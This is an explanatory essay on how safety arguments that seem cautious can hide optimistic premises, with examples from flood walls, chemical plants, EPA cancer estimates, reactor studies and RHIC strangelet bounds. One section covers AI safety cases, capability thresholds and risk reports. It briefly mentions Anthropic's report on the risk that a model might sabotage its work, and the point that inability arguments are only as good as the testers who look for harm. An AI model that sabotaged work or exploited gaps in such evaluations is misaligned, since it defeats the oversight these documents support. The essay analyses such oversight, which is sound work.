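# Selective pessimism and the hidden optimistic premise in AI risk and safety arguments

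## What it means to call a safety argument conservative

A safety argument gives reasons to believe that a system, such as a dam, an aircraft or an AI model, is unlikely to cause serious harm. People who write such arguments often assume the worst wherever they are unsure, then call the result conservative, meaning that it errs on the side of overstating the risk. Selective pessimism, which is a descriptive phrase and not an established technical term, means assuming the worst about some premises of an argument while making a favourable assumption about at least one other. An argument with this flaw can look very cautious and still make a system appear much safer than it is.

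In an invented example, engineers planning a flood wall for a river town assume the heaviest rain on record, concrete poured at two thirds of the specified strength, and twenty years of neglect by the council. They calculate that even then the river would peak forty centimetres below the top and the wall would stand. But a road runs through a four-metre gap in the wall, and the engineers take it for granted that a steel gate will slide shut across the gap when the river rises.

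The engineers' argument has premises such as "the concrete has at least two thirds of its specified strength" and "the gate closes", and its conclusion is "the town stays dry". The gate premise is load-bearing, meaning that if it is false, the conclusion fails even when every other premise holds. If the gate's motor sticks, any spring flood that reaches the road will enter the main street, even without record rain and even if the concrete is perfect. The gate premise is also optimistic, meaning that if it is false, the risk is larger than the argument suggests.

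A premise isn't faulty just because the conclusion depends on it. The town's safety also depends on the rain premise, since rain far beyond the record would overtop the wall, but the engineers chose a rainfall figure that real weather will seldom exceed. They left no such margin in their assumption about the gate. This gap doesn't prove that the town is in danger, because the gate may be excellent, with a monthly test and a hand crank for power cuts. But in that case, most of the evidence for the town's safety is evidence about the gate, and the engineers' calculations include none of it.

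### The "even if" argument

The engineers argued, as people defending risky systems often do, that the system would be safe even under conditions much worse than anyone expects, and is therefore safe under the conditions people do expect. Yudkowsky (2001) used this reasoning as a design rule in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of how to build AI that benefits people. He argued that an AI that stays benevolent when it commands advanced nanotechnology would probably stay benevolent in charge of a city's traffic lights, just as a bridge built for tanks will carry a minivan. An AI's benevolence in charge of traffic lights would not show that it would stay benevolent when commanding nanotechnology.

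Suppose a system is safe under harsh conditions H. To conclude that it is also safe under the real conditions R, we need two more premises: that R is no worse than H in any respect that matters, and that easing a condition never makes the system less safe. Both premises hold for the minivan, since it is lighter than a tank and a bridge never collapses because its load is too light. The first premise is in doubt for the flood wall, because real conditions are probably milder than the assumed ones for rain, concrete and maintenance but may be worse for the gate. If R is worse than H in even one respect that matters, the conclusion does not follow, however wide the margin is elsewhere.

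Conservative arguments are appealing largely because they avoid disputes. A sceptic and an optimist can both accept the calculation without settling how good the concrete really is. The pessimistic assumptions also look like concessions. A reader who has seen the engineers make them about rain, concrete and maintenance may well also trust their assumption about the gate, even though they made no such concession there.

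Arguments about AI take this form too. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out templates that AI developers could use to argue that their systems are safe. In an inability argument, a developer claims that its AI could not cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the AI may well be able to cause a catastrophe but claims that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. A developer who grants the unmonitored servers therefore relies on tests of what the AI can do, and one who grants the dangerous ability relies on tests of how it behaves. An inability argument requires that the testers be about as good as real users at thinking of ways to do harm, and Clymer and colleagues concede that developers could find this difficult to justify.

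### Three senses of "conservative"

Engineers who assume weak concrete make a conservative assumption, but their conclusion is conservative only if the argument as a whole overstates the risk. The flood wall argument relies on three conservative assumptions, and its conclusion may still be far too optimistic. People also call a forecast conservative when it predicts little change, such as slow growth or familiar technology. This sense of the word doesn't imply caution about harm and can conflict with it.

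To call an assumption conservative, one has to say which loss it guards against. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2001 with a toll bridge, in a passage that Bensinger (2023) quotes at length in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*. For the bridge's finances, the conservative assumption is that half as many drivers as expected will turn up. For its structure, the conservative assumption is that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. The first guards against the lender's ruin and the second against the bridge's collapse. The low traffic figure that is conservative in the financial plan would be an optimistic premise in the structural calculation.

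Yudkowsky drew the same contrast for AI between the assumptions that sound sober in a forecast and those a designer should make.

| Question | Conservative as a forecast | Conservative for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| How long does AI take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| How much power does it have? | It must cooperate with people to succeed and survive | It has its own nanotechnology and need not bargain |
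| How much will its mind change while its good aims have to survive? | A little | Drastically |
| What if something goes wrong? | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version can afford no unrecoverable error |

A safety argument that borrows from the middle column picks up optimistic premises that sound prudent. Bensinger thinks that many machine learning researchers reason this way, and he would rather not call such forecasts conservative, because calling them that confuses "sounds normal" with "robust to uncertainty". One reader objected that planning for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will speed up its traffic a millionfold. Bensinger replied that he was asking for less than engineers routinely do. Engineers guard against one-in-a-thousand failures, and he wanted people who give an extreme scenario a one-in-ten chance to act on that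 estimate. His reply answers people who hold such estimates but not someone with a reasoned case that the chance is far smaller, and he aimed it at people who have no such case.

Yudkowsky warned that engineers can always make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible to solve. He also wrote that he pictured a very fast takeoff (the jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it) partly because he thought it was the most likely outcome. His cautious design assumption was therefore also a sincere prediction, and readers can easily lose track of which one he means in a given sentence.

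### Reasons for assuming the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) argued that researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, often confuse several different reasons for assuming the worst case. He admitted that he had done so himself until the week he wrote it. He credited Mary Phuong with the idea of sorting these reasons by asking whether the worst case is something to believe or only something to work on.

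Sometimes a developer should expect the worst case, because an adversary is looking for it. Suppose that an AI with bad aims proposes plans and ten clever people check them. Harmful plans that would get past the checkers may be very rare among all possible plans, but the AI is searching for one, so their rarity offers little protection. To claim safety, the developer has to show that no such plan exists or that the AI cannot find one. Blocking only some of the ways past the checkers achieves little. An argument that meets this standard does support a claim about overall safety with respect to that adversary.

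Training an AI is different because the training process is not aimed at producing a dangerous model. The chance of getting one depends on how common dangerous models are among those that training could yield, so if half are dangerous, the chance is a half. A developer can use this reasoning to estimate a probability, high or low, but would be overstating the case by treating one conceivable bad model as proof of failure. Shlegeris also reports Ryan Greenblatt's point that people's plans tend to be too optimistic in general. That is a good reason to raise the estimate of danger, but it cannot show that anything is safe.

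Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is seldom true, but a method that stays secure under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. According to Shlegeris, alignment researchers do the same when they design a training method as if nobody had tools for inspecting a model's inner workings. This is another "even if" argument, so it supports a safety claim only if the method works under the harsh assumption and the assumption covers everything that matters. For example, encryption that defeats an eavesdropper doesn't protect messages from a thief who has copied the key from a laptop.

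Other worst cases only guide where researchers put their effort. Shlegeris imagines that humanity's chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, as alignment research progresses. The slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%, so the same piece of research changes the chance roughly 25 times as much in the middle as at either end. A researcher who thinks catastrophe unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than expected, while one who thinks it likely should work on scenarios better than expected. These are sensible ways to allocate time, but they provide no evidence about how safe the world is. If the more pessimistic researcher's working assumption were used in a safety argument, it would be an optimistic premise.

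Shlegeris also describes preventing unlikely failures one by one, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI's training data and poisoning it. He guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible as that. Preventing any one of them is useful, but a claim of overall safety would have to address them all and give some assurance that none had been missed.

### Safety cases, capability thresholds and risk reports

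AI companies now put their safety arguments into formal documents. The oldest model for these is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to other fields, including cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Regulators set a goal, and the operator argues that it has met the goal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute took up safety cases as a research topic the same year.

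In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. One of the company's guidelines is directly relevant to selective pessimism. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese news site, that a colleague writes a dissenting report on each safety case, looking for flaws, and the training team has to respond.

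Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, doubt that AI developers have borrowed much more from it than the name "safety case". They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, not because test planes haven't crashed. They think too many AI safety cases rely on the developer having looked for problems in a finished model and found none. Such a case depends heavily on the premise that the search was good enough.

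A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said an AI model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company's first such policy, in 2023, paired capability levels with required safeguards and included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. The company does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting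 the framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

When a safety policy uses thresholds, much depends on the judgement that a model is still below them. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Instead of relying on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

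Later that month Anthropic committed to publishing such documents, called risk reports, every three to six months. In a risk report, an AI company argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose, given its safeguards. Anthropic's reports are to cover the ways its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Unlike a safety case, which must conclude that the system is safe enough, a risk report can conclude that the remaining risk is significant. The company may still go ahead if it explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

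## How pessimistic and optimistic assumptions combine

Many safety documents put a number on a risk, such as one chance in a million per year of a deadly gas release. Analysts calculate the number by putting estimates into a formula, and they usually try to make the result cautious by choosing high estimates. Whether this works depends on the formula as well as the estimates.

### The upper-bound rule

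Some risks depend on several inputs and never fall when one input rises while the others stay fixed. If an analyst sets every input to such a risk at or above its true value, the calculated risk is an upper bound on the true risk. This is because replacing the true values with the analyst's figures one at a time raises the result or leaves it unchanged at each step. In symbols, if *f* is the risk as a function of its inputs, *x*ᵢ is the true value of input *i*, and *a*ᵢ ≥ *x*ᵢ is the analyst's figure for it, then *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ≥ *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

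For some quantities, the cautious estimate is the low one. Stronger concrete makes a flood wall safer, so a cautious engineer assumes the concrete is weaker than it probably is.

The rule is useful because the analyst doesn't need to know how far off any input is, but it assumes the formula is correct. High inputs can still produce a low answer if the formula leaves out a hazard or treats failures that tend to happen together as independent.

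If even one input is below its true value, the conclusion is no longer guaranteed. It may still be true, because the other inputs may be high enough to make up the difference. But someone now has to show that they are, which requires some idea of how far too low that one input could be.

The requirement that risk never falls when an input rises is also easier to violate than it seems. In *Understanding Relative Risk*, El-Shanawany (2014) considered a safety system with two independent barriers, one of which engineers sometimes switch off for maintenance. His best estimate is that each barrier fails once in 1,000 demands, but a cautious analyst enters once in 100. Using the best estimate, the system fails once in a million demands with both barriers on and once in 1,000 with one off, so maintenance makes failure 1,000 times as likely. Using the cautious figure, it fails once in 10,000 demands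 with both on and once in 100 with one off, so maintenance makes failure only 100 times as likely.

If maintenance takes twelve hours a year, those twelve hours account for 58% of the year's risk on the best estimates and 12% on the cautious ones. The cautious estimates overstate the total risk, as intended, but understate the share from maintenance, because raising the failure rates increases the total proportionally more than it increases the risk during maintenance. El-Shanawany calls the result a "hidden optimism". A plant manager who used the cautious figures to decide whether a maintenance job could safely run for a few more hours would be relying on an optimistic premise produced by pessimistic failure rates.

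### Multiplying

In another invented example, a chemical company wants to know the yearly chance that a gas leak kills someone in the next village. Its analysts multiply the probabilities of seven steps, each given the ones before: a leak starts, the detector misses it, the shut-off valve sticks, and four more. Each probability is really 1 in 10, so the true risk is 1 in 10 million.

The analysts set six of the seven factors at 3 in 10. Each is three times too high, so together they overstate the risk by a factor of 3⁶, or 729. For the valve, however, the analysts use the manufacturer's brochure figure of 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times too low. Their overall estimate is about 1 in 137 million. The true risk is nearly 14 times as high, since 10,000 divided by 729 is about 13.7.

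When factors are multiplied, pessimism about one can offset optimism about another. If the brochure's figure had been only 500 times too low, the margin of 729 would have covered the error, and the company would have had a true upper bound despite the bad premise. With nine factors set three times too high, the margin would have been 19,683, enough to cover even the actual error. But the analysts can't tell whether their margin is big enough unless they know how often valves stick, and they can't learn that by studying the detector and the village.

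### Adding

Suppose the analysts redo the leak calculation properly and bound the risk at 1 in 100,000, a hundred times its true value of 1 in 10 million. But the site also has an old storage tank that nobody thought to include, and the chance that it ruptures and kills someone is 1 in 1,000 a year. The total risk is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the company's supposed upper bound.

The margin on the leak gives no information about the risk from the tank, because the analysts based it entirely on detectors, valves and wind. Even if the company made a leak impossible, the total risk would fall by only about one part in 10,000. The analysts' estimate would cover the tank if they overstated the risk from the leak by a factor of about 10,000, but they would have no reason to choose that factor unless they already knew about the tank.

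Leaving out a hazard is the same as entering zero for it, the most optimistic input possible. If the analysts had entered zero for the valve, the whole product would have been zero and someone would have asked why. A zero is harder to notice in a sum because the other terms still add up to a plausible total.

Most risk assessments of complicated systems treat each route to disaster as a chain of events that must all happen. They multiply the probabilities within each chain, then add up the chains. A pessimistic estimate can therefore offset a large optimistic error in the same chain, but it offsets errors in other chains only by the absolute amount it adds to the total. Overstating a 1-in-10-million route a hundredfold adds roughly 1 in 100,000, so it can offset omitted risks totaling at most about that much.

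The flood risk in the previous section is also a sum, and the engineers' forty centimetres of spare height reduces only the risk of the river overtopping the wall.

### When pessimism overshoots

Analysts rarely know the true value of an input, so they often choose an estimate that they think it has only a small chance of exceeding. If they choose the 95th percentile, for example, there is a 5% chance that the true value is higher. When analysts do this for several inputs and multiply them, the result is usually far more cautious than any single choice.

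If a risk is the product of several independent factors and an analyst uses the same high percentile for each, the resulting estimate falls at an even higher percentile of the risk. Bogen (1994) described this effect in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* and also called it "creeping safety". It is easiest to calculate when the factors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Analysts often use lognormal distributions for quantities they know only to within a factor of, say, three or ten.

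Suppose an estimate multiplies the 95th percentiles of *n* independent lognormal factors whose logarithms all have standard deviation σ. On the logarithmic scale, each percentile lies 1.645σ above its factor's median. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the estimate lies 1.645*n*σ above the product's median. But the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only σ√*n*, because some factors will probably turn out high while others turn out low. The estimate is therefore 1.645√*n* standard deviations above the median.

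| Factors, each at its 95th percentile | Standard deviations above the middle | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 |
| 6 | 4.03 | 99.997th | 1 in 36,000 |

An analyst with four factors who wanted a 1-in-20 chance of being too low therefore ends up with a 1-in-2,000 chance.

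*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compared two measures of the overshoot: the percentile at which the estimate falls, as in the table, and the ratio of the estimate to the value the analyst was aiming for. Suppose the 95th percentile of each of four factors is three times its median (the value the truth is equally likely to be above or below). The stacked estimate, which multiplies the four 95th percentiles, is 81 times the median of the product. The product's own 95th percentile is only 9 times its median, so the estimate is nine times the intended value. In one of El-Shanawany's examples, multiplying the 95th percentiles of the safety barriers' failure probabilities gave 14 in a million, while the true 95th percentile of the combined failure probability was 3.7 in a million.

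Cullen examined products of lognormal factors and five published simulations, and found that compounding was dramatic in some cases and slight in others. One reason, which follows from the arithmetic above, is that compounding is slight when one factor is much more uncertain than the rest. If the 95th percentile is a hundred times the median for one factor but only 20% above the median for three others, multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives an estimate near the 97th percentile of the product. Compounding also depends on whether the factors are independent. If all four always rise and fall together, high values of one are never offset by low values of another, and the product of their 95th percentiles is exactly the 95th percentile of the product.

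### The dispute over toxic chemicals

People argued for years about whether the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overshoots like this when it estimates how much cancer various chemicals cause. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) examined the agency's procedure and found choices at every stage that pushed the estimate up. To estimate how much of a chemical escapes, the EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It also assumed that new dyes would stay in use for 40 years, when their average economic life was less than a third of that. To estimate exposure, it imagined a person who spends their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

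The choices with the largest effect came in the last stage, where assessors estimate how many cancers a given exposure causes. Most of the data came from animals given very high doses, and the EPA typically assumed that risk falls only in proportion to the dose. This assumption often gave risk estimates hundreds or thousands of times higher than those from other models fitted to the same data. The EPA converted doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimate by a factor of about 13. It also counted both benign and malignant tumours.

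Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that if five independent factors are each set at twice their expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. They also cited a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which decision analysts tried two alternatives for each of three factors and got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. The EPA's procedures would have picked the top of that range. That spread is good evidence that the agency's figure was very uncertain, but weaker evidence that it was too high, since Nichols and Zeckhauser say that nobody could tell which set of assumptions was best.

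Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, made a narrower complaint about Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. The EPA had decided that after a clean-up, no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its target. It then told assessors which exposure figures to use. Burmaster and Harris argued that these figures compound, so that clean-ups protect people far more than the policy requires. Their criticism compares the EPA's guidance with its own stated aim, so it doesn't depend on how much protection is right.

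The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* describes a similar tendency in the British nuclear industry. It calls excessive caution "relatively common" and lists an unexpectedly large, complex and expensive safety case as one symptom.

Finkel (1989), in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, also objected to the EPA's estimates, but he thought critics were counting the pessimistic assumptions and overlooking the optimistic ones, which are harder to see because nobody writes them down. Assessors commonly ignored indirect exposures, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from hot shower water, even though these were often larger than the direct ones. They also assumed that people all respond to a carcinogen alike, as inbred laboratory rats do, though some people are probably much more susceptible than others.

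Leaving out the shower, like leaving out the storage tank, omits a term from a sum. Assuming that everyone is equally susceptible sets an input too low for some people. If Finkel is right about either, the upper-bound rule does not apply to these estimates, however many cautious choices went into them. That wouldn't show that the estimates were too low overall, so he turned to measurements. Harvard researchers had found that the proportional dose model was not unduly cautious on average, and that for many chemicals the best-fitting curve was steeper at low doses than at high ones. Models of how pollution spreads often predicted less of it than instruments found. For about two dozen substances, researchers could compare cautious predictions from animals with cancers in people, and on average the two agreed fairly well.

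That last comparison is the most direct evidence on either side, but it covers only two dozen substances, which Finkel admits is not many. He also notes that the human data mostly came from small groups of relatively healthy workers, so the real dangers may be greater. And the comparison tests only the step from dose to cancer, not whether assuming a person who never leaves the most polluted spot makes up for leaving out exposure from showering.

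Nichols and Zeckhauser give an example that supports Finkel's point as well as their own. In 1985 the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol, and critics objected that this would put more benzene, a carcinogen, into the air. The agency had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from heavily exposed workers to tiny doses, and from working-age men to the whole population. For lead, it counted heart disease only in white men aged 40 to 59, and it ignored any harm to children whose blood lead was below the official danger level. Comparing the two risks therefore meant comparing a pessimistic estimate with an optimistic one. Lead still looked far worse, with perhaps 5,000 preventable deaths a year, compared with fewer than four cancer cases a year from benzene at service stations. The agency made the right decision, but Nichols and Zeckhauser think it was lucky that the gap was so wide.

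The committee behind a later National Academies report on the EPA's methods could not agree on the matter either, so it printed both Finkel's restated case and a rebuttal. Finkel's appendix, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, describes one camp that can point to many assumptions that each seem to add caution, and another that sees "a mix of conservative, neutral, and anti-conservative assumptions". The rebuttal, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, favours the best available science and middle-of-the-range estimates over built-in caution.

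### Being unlikely to be too low and being high enough

Both sides of this dispute give an important role to the expected risk, the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to base most decisions on it. In their example, scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes cancer in 1 person in 100,000, and a 10% chance that it causes it in 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000, which is about a fifth of the cautious figure but almost twice the most likely one.

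Finkel treats the expected risk as the minimum for a cautious estimate, and he warns that it can be surprisingly high. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, is an example. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, yet only about one home in five was above 10, because a few homes with very high levels pulled the average up. The expected value of an uncertain risk is often pulled up in the same way, because the risk can't be less than zero but can be many times larger than expected.

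The National Academies appendix shows that if one standard deviation of uncertainty in a lognormal quantity is a factor of 10 in either direction, the average is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. If it is a factor of 25, the average and the 95th percentile are almost the same, so using the 95th percentile is barely more cautious than using the average.

This changes how we should interpret the 99.95th percentile in the table. A percentile measures how often an estimate will be too low, but not by how much. When the 95th percentile of each of four factors is three times its median, the stacked estimate is about 33 times the expected risk, and the critics' complaint is fair. But if one standard deviation in each factor is a 55-fold change, the expected risk is around 300 times the stacked estimate, even though that estimate is still at the 99.95th percentile.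 This happens because the expected risk depends mostly on rare cases in which the risk is enormous. Uncertainty that wide is extreme, and no probability can be above 1, which limits the effect in practice.

This objection doesn't apply to Nichols and Zeckhauser's figure of 32, because they set each of their five factors at twice its expected value, not at a chosen percentile. Whether the EPA's inputs were above their expected values still has to be checked one chemical at a time.

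### Replacing pessimism with realism in reactor studies

Nuclear analysts have tried to remove accumulated pessimism from their own work. In 1982 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, published a study of reactor siting that estimated the harm from severe accidents. Chang, Schaperow and colleagues (2012), in *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report*, revisited the subject for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, partly to address conservative aspects of earlier analyses. They modelled selected accidents at two plants, Peach Bottom and Surry, using newer accident simulations and current emergency plans, and found smaller consequences than the 1982 study had.

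It is less clear how much of the difference came from removing pessimism. Lyman (2011), in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident*, examined a 2010 draft of the Peach Bottom analysis that his organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, had obtained. For the faster of two accidents in which the plant loses power, the draft put the average risk of a fatal cancer within 50 miles at 160 in a million, or 880 deaths among 5.5 million people. When the commission's analysts instead used the worst release of radiation from the 1982 study, the risk was only about three times as high. Lyman considers a factor of three too small to mean much, given the uncertainties. He compared only one measure of harm for one plant, using a draft, so his figure doesn't show how much the two studies differ in other respects.

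Lyman also found assumptions in the draft that would understate the consequences if they were wrong. The analysts had assumed that 99.5% of the people within ten miles would leave within five and a quarter hours of being told about the accident. They had also assumed that a fifth of the people between ten and twenty miles away would leave in the same time without being warned or ordered to go. In the faster accident, radioactive material starts to escape after about eight hours, so most people living nearest would avoid the early exposure if the evacuation went to plan.

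The draft's results were also averages over many kinds of weather. Analysts need an average to calculate expected harm, but it isn't an upper bound. In the 1982 study, the average for Peach Bottom was 2,800 eventual cancer deaths within 500 miles, and the worst case was 37,000.

Finally, the draft contained no new analysis of the kind of accident behind the worst 1982 figures, in which a large pipe breaks, the reactor loses its coolant and the containment building fails early. Lyman argues that including it would have narrowed the gap between the two studies. Analysts can reasonably leave out an accident rare enough to add almost nothing to the total risk, but they need evidence about how often it would happen, and a more realistic simulation of a power failure doesn't provide any.

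## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

Analysts can set every input above its true value and still understate a risk, because the upper-bound rule works only if the formula is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines this problem when the stakes are enormous and the calculated probability is tiny. Suppose experts report a one-in-a-billion chance of some catastrophe. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The experts can allow for mistakes in parts of the argument, but not for every way the whole argument might be wrong.

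Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument being sound, and read P(X | A) as the probability of X if A is true. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The experts have estimated only P(X | A). In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts its probability in that case at one in a thousand. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, and the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the experts had called the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

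The correction matters only when the reported probability is very low. If the experts had said one in ten, an extra one in a million would make no practical difference.

Ord and colleagues estimated the chance of a flaw from how often journals retract papers. A study of biomedical research found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers, but estimated between 1 and 10 per thousand if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted, but physics may be more reliable than biomedicine, and many errors don't change a paper's conclusion. One in a thousand is therefore only a reasonable guess at the chance that a safety argument is flawed.

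### Theory, model and calculation

Analysts often distinguish doubts about a model from doubts about the numbers they put into it. Ord and colleagues thought this left out arithmetic errors and failures of the underlying science, so they divided an argument into its theory, model and calculations. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for instance, astronomers take a theory of gravity, model the relevant bodies with their positions and masses, and calculate the orbits. The probability that the argument is sound is then P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C means that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity is false in detail but adequate for most asteroids.

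People make calculation errors even when they are trying hard. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues guess that risk analysts make a mistake in perhaps one simple calculation in a thousand. Errors in theory are rarer but can be larger. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, around a hundredth of its actual age. Nobody knew at the time that radioactive decay produces heat.

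Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, is a good example of a failed model. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They knew the relevant physics and the stakes were obvious, yet their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel. That reaction supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

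A cautious planner who took the top of the predicted range would have prepared for 8 megatons, barely half the actual yield. The range allowed for uncertainty about the reactions in the model but not for the missing one, which the designers had in effect set to zero, like the forgotten storage tank at the chemical plant. Ord and colleagues therefore conclude that choosing the most extreme values compatible with the data isn't enough. An estimate also has to hold up if the theory, the model or the arithmetic is wrong.

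### The strangelet bound

Their main test case was particle physics. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to expect any strangelet to be positively charged, and so harmless in ordinary matter, but they didn't understand quark matter well enough to be certain.

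The usual argument for safety was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris flies onward at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet would probably break up before it stopped, but a head-on collision between two beams could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

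Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift among the gas, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, so such strangelets must be very rare. They calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would make about 20 billion collisions a year, which put the yearly risk below 2 in a billion. They called this limit "fool-proof" and described their reasoning as "a succession of worst-case choices". For example, they assumed that only the heaviest nuclei could make strangelets, and only at RHIC's energy or above.

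Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the calculated limit of 2 in a billion. But an error in one step wouldn't mean that RHIC was dangerous. The possibility of error adds more than 2 in a billion to the risk only if the chance of disaster, given an error, is above roughly 1 in 1.5 million.

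Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate by looking for premises that might fail. Dar and colleagues had assumed that a strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light would survive its collisions with hydrogen. Their limit depends on the cube of that threshold speed, so if the true threshold were a hundredth of the speed of light, the limit would be a thousand times weaker. They also assumed that strangelets last long enough to end up in a star. A strangelet that lasted one second could still start destroying the Earth from inside a laboratory, but in space it would be gone long before any star formed.

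Both premises are optimistic. If the second fails, the supernova rate is no evidence about RHIC, however pessimistic the other choices were. Kent argued more generally that anyone who wants to establish a tiny limit on a risk this way must be just as confident of every premise behind it.

RHIC's official reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, accepted in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (revised in 2000) that the supernova limit "evaporates" if strangelets are short-lived. They still thought RHIC safe, because theory gave separate reasons to doubt that dangerous strangelets could exist or that RHIC could make them. They added that no limit is possible if critics may make "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They were right that a loophole in the astronomical evidence doesn't make dangerous strangelets any likelier, but it does leave the safety case resting on the theoretical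 reasons alone, and nobody had estimated how likely those were to be wrong.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) later asked whether the limit would be good enough even if it were correct. Over RHIC's planned ten years, it allowed a risk of 2 in 100 million, which for 6 billion people is an expected 120 deaths. The limit was only an upper bound, and the true risk may well have been zero. But people who rely on the limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high, and Kent doubted that anyone would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. His paper mistakenly doubled one of the reviewers' figures, which he corrected only in 2015, after the legal scholar Eric Johnson queried it.

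### Evidence that only survivors can see

Another fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹, so they put the risk below 2 in 10³⁶.

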